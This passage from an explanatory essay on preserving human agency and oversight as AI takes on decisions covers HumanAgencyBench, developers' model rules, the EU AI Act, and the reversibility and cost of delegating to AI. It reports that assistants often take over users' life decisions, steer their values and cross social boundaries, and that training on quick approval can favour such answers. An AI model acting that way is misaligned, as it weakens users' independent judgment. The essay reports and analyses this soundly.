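These indicators also measure only the influence people have now, so the world called Drift would score higher than the one called Lease. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question the tipping points beyond which people could not recover their influence.

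### Assistants that leave the choice to people

Developers could also build assistants that encourage people to think for themselves. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they think support human agency, using 500 invented user messages for each behaviour. A separate AI model graded each answer out of ten, deducting points for each fault.

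| Behaviour | What the user does in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24% |
| Avoids changing the user's values | Weighs an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, against something like money | 42% |
| Corrects misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 40% |
| Leaves important decisions to the user | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39% |
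| Encourages learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 34% |
| Keeps social boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, for example, a romantic partner | 33% |

When users asked for a life decision, the typical assistant hesitated but then recommended something. On these requests, Anthropic's models averaged 60% and xAI's averaged 18%. Anthropic's models also scored best overall, but they scored worst, with 25%, on leaving users' unusual values alone.

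Newer models have replaced all of these, so the changes between generations are more informative than the rankings. Twelve of the older models almost never asked clarifying questions, while four of the newest scored between 62% and 81%. On social boundaries, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored about 90%, but its Claude 4 models scored only 12% to 24%. Developers can evidently produce such behaviour, but more capable models don't automatically have it, and later models can lose it.

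The benchmark doesn't show whether these behaviours help anyone stay independent. Each test is one message and one answer, and Sturgeon and colleagues recommend randomised trials to study the effects on people. If an assistant refused to recommend a nursing home, the daughter might think harder about her father's wishes, or she might ask a different assistant.

People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people graded some of the answers, their agreement with one another was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore warn developers not to train for a high score. A model trained that way might ask many pointless questions.

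### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for their models that mention users' independence. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to shape Claude's values, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but if she has said she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account. If she relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other support too.

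Askell and Carlsmith apply a similar standard to beliefs, and want people's trust in AI to work like sensible trust in an encyclopedia. People can sensibly trust an encyclopedia they can't check, provided they have good reason to think it's accurate and would trust it less if it became unreliable.

Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic itself. Claude is meant to see itself as one of the "many hands" whose cooperation such attempts have historically needed. If this worked, it would replace part of the protection that people lose when states stop needing them. But that protection would depend on the AI's values, and on nobody being able to train those values away.

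OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI's models should follow a chain of command made up of the company's published rules and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own, citing the value of human autonomy. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help users make their own best decisions without steering them towards an agenda.

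The two approaches can fail in opposite ways. If the daughter tells an assistant to stop asking questions and just decide, an obedient one respects her wish and takes over the decision. One that considers what she would endorse on reflection may serve her better, but it has to judge what that is, which risks the paternalism that Askell and Carlsmith warn against.

Published rules show what a company intends, but Anthropic says Claude doesn't always follow them. To test the rules, researchers could repeat the study of 1.5 million conversations on later models and check whether the rates of severe potential for distortion have fallen.

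Training on users' approval can work against such rules. Suppose 80% of users approve when an assistant picks a nursing home for their father, and 65% approve when it instead asks what he would miss most. Training on these ratings favours picking the home. If the users who were asked the question are happier with their choice a year later, the ratings won't reflect that, because users gave them within seconds.

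It is uncertain how strong this effect is. Users approve of conversations with potential for distortion more often than average, but the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested was close to neutral. Developers could ask users again after a few months. This would reveal advice that people had come to regret, but not influence they had never noticed.

### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The category includes many systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a welfare benefit or asylum. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

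The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start for most of these uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

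So nobody can say yet how well Article 14 works. Earlier research suggests that reviewers often miss a system's errors, and they seem to do better when they have information that didn't come from the system. A benefits office could comply on paper with a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary. Article 14 also concerns the oversight of a system in use, and doesn't require the office to keep enough trained staff to manage without the system.

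An older EU rule, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, with some exceptions. A company might try to avoid this rule by having a person sign each decision. In 2023, the EU's highest court made that harder by ruling that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Courts can therefore examine how a decision was made as well as who signed it.

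### Decisions reserved for people

Some people want to keep certain decisions away from AI altogether. Pope Leo XIV told a meeting at the Vatican on 30 October 2026 that some decisions must never be delegated. He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under human oversight (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026). He wants that oversight to be "effective, informed, and responsible", in the English version quoted in *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026).

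A rule that forbids judges to delegate parole decisions bars an AI system from making them, while a rule that only requires oversight lets the system make them as long as a judge can really overrule it. The second rule allows much more delegation, and it depends on the same kind of reviewer as Article 14 does.

The Pope fears that someone on a list of suspects becomes a mere piece of data, and that if AI systems had legal personhood, their victims would have no human being to hold responsible. Both reasons would still apply if AI made fewer mistakes than people. But someone who judges decisions only by their results would still want to know how many lives would be lost by keeping humans in control.

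He also urged governments to take steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Three weeks later, the 128 parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding treaty. But the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. A group of experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and governments will decide later whether it should be binding.

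Speed is one reason it is hard to keep weapons under human control. Some naval guns already fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. A treaty could allow that and still ban machines from choosing which people to kill, but armed forces would have to trust their enemies to obey the ban.

### Keeping many futures open

All these measures protect people's influence without saying what they should use it for. MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia", which Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* describes as a halfway stage that puts society on course for a nearly ideal future, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

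MacAskill suggests that society should preserve a wide range of possible futures, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange debates so that better arguments win over time, though this list is provisional. He contrasts this approach with two others. People who design a perfect society and aim for it will probably get it wrong, since most past utopias look dreadful to us. Those who only solve the most urgent problem have no way to choose between, for example, speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser first.

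Viatopia doesn't necessarily require human control. In MacAskill's more precise definition, a society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose people gave permanent control of everything to an AI system that had a 60% chance of creating the best feasible future and a 40% chance of creating a worthless one. The expected value would be 60% of the best, so this society would seem to qualify, even though nobody could change course. On this view, keeping options open is a way to reach a good future, and Bentham's Bulldog could share that goal without agreeing on how to reach it.

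MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which means closing off some options. One reader doubts that humanity could ever agree on such a plan. Another asks whether an aligned superintelligence wouldn't answer these questions much better than people would.

### Could people take the decision back?

People who disagree about the ideal future can still ask whether a particular hand-over to AI is reversible. It is reversible only if somebody has the legal right to reverse it, the skill to do the job, the information to do it well, and an incentive to try.

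Suppose a county lets an AI system dispatch its ambulances. The average wait falls from 11 minutes to 8. Five years later, people in remote villages complain that they wait 25 minutes, because the system keeps most ambulances near the towns. The council considers going back to human dispatchers.

| What the council needs | Situation after five years | What could have preserved it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal right | The council can cancel the contract with six months' notice | The contract already does |
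| Skill | Three trained dispatchers remain, and a round-the-clock service needs twelve | Regular practice on recordings of old calls |
| Information | The supplier holds the call records and the estimates of travel times | A copy that the county can use by itself |
| Incentive | Average waits would rise, and voters would blame the council for any deaths | A scheduled review with separate figures for the villages |

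This arrangement is legally reversible, but if it takes nine months to train a dispatcher, the county would have no proper service for three months after the contract ended. The lack of any one of the four can prevent a return.

The incentive is the hardest to judge. If the council keeps the system because it saves lives, the delegation is working and nobody has lost anything by keeping it. It is more worrying if the council has concluded that human dispatchers would serve the county better, but is unwilling to go through the dangerous months of switching back.

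Keeping people ready to take over from an AI system costs money. Suppose a county pays €150,000 a year to keep twelve reserve dispatchers in practice, and each year there is a 1% chance that it will need them and lose €20 million if it has none. Without the reserve team, the expected loss is €200,000 a year, so the practice is worth paying for. Ten counties could share one team for €15,000 each, but if all ten used the same AI system and it failed everywhere at once, the team could cover only one of them.

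The test has limits. Taking back the power to dispatch ambulances doesn't help patients who have already died waiting. And if residents had come to care only about the average wait because they saw that figure every month, they might never think to ask for that power back.

### What restraint would cost

If the county had kept its human dispatchers from the start, its patients would have waited three minutes longer on average, and some would have died. Keeping decisions in human hands often has drawbacks like these. Kulveit and colleagues accept that their proposals would sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and add that the more people lose by following a rule, the harder they will try to get around it. A company may keep a person formally in charge but let the AI decide.

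Countries that delegate less to AI might also fall behind those that delegate more. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence. They argue this without measuring the disadvantage, which depends heavily on whether restraint lowers a country's output once or slows its growth every year. If human oversight lowers output by 5% but doesn't affect growth, the country stays 5% behind. If oversight reduces growth to 3% a year while a rival grows at 5%, the country's economy is about a third smaller than the rival's after twenty years.

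Reserving a few decisions for people, such as parole or going to war, probably has a cost of the first kind. Requiring a person to approve every step of research could well have a cost of the second kind. This is a reason to choose carefully which decisions to reserve, although war is also where governments most fear being slower than an enemy.

Taxes could reduce the pressure within a country. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing revenue from AI progressively and using some of it to subsidise human participation in important sectors. In the example of the thousand organisations, each gained 4.99 units by delegating, so a tax of 5 units on delegating would stop them all. But if each delegation did so little harm that everyone gained from it, the same tax would make them all poorer. A tax in one country also wouldn't bind competitors abroad, and Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on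 AI's influence to be stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

They also propose making human decisions faster and better, so that people lose less by keeping them. Democratic procedures could become quicker and more representative, and AI "delegates" could represent people's interests in negotiations that move too fast for humans to follow. A villager who wanted more ambulances might then have an advocate as capable as the supplier's system, though she would still have to find out whether the advocate was acting in her interest.
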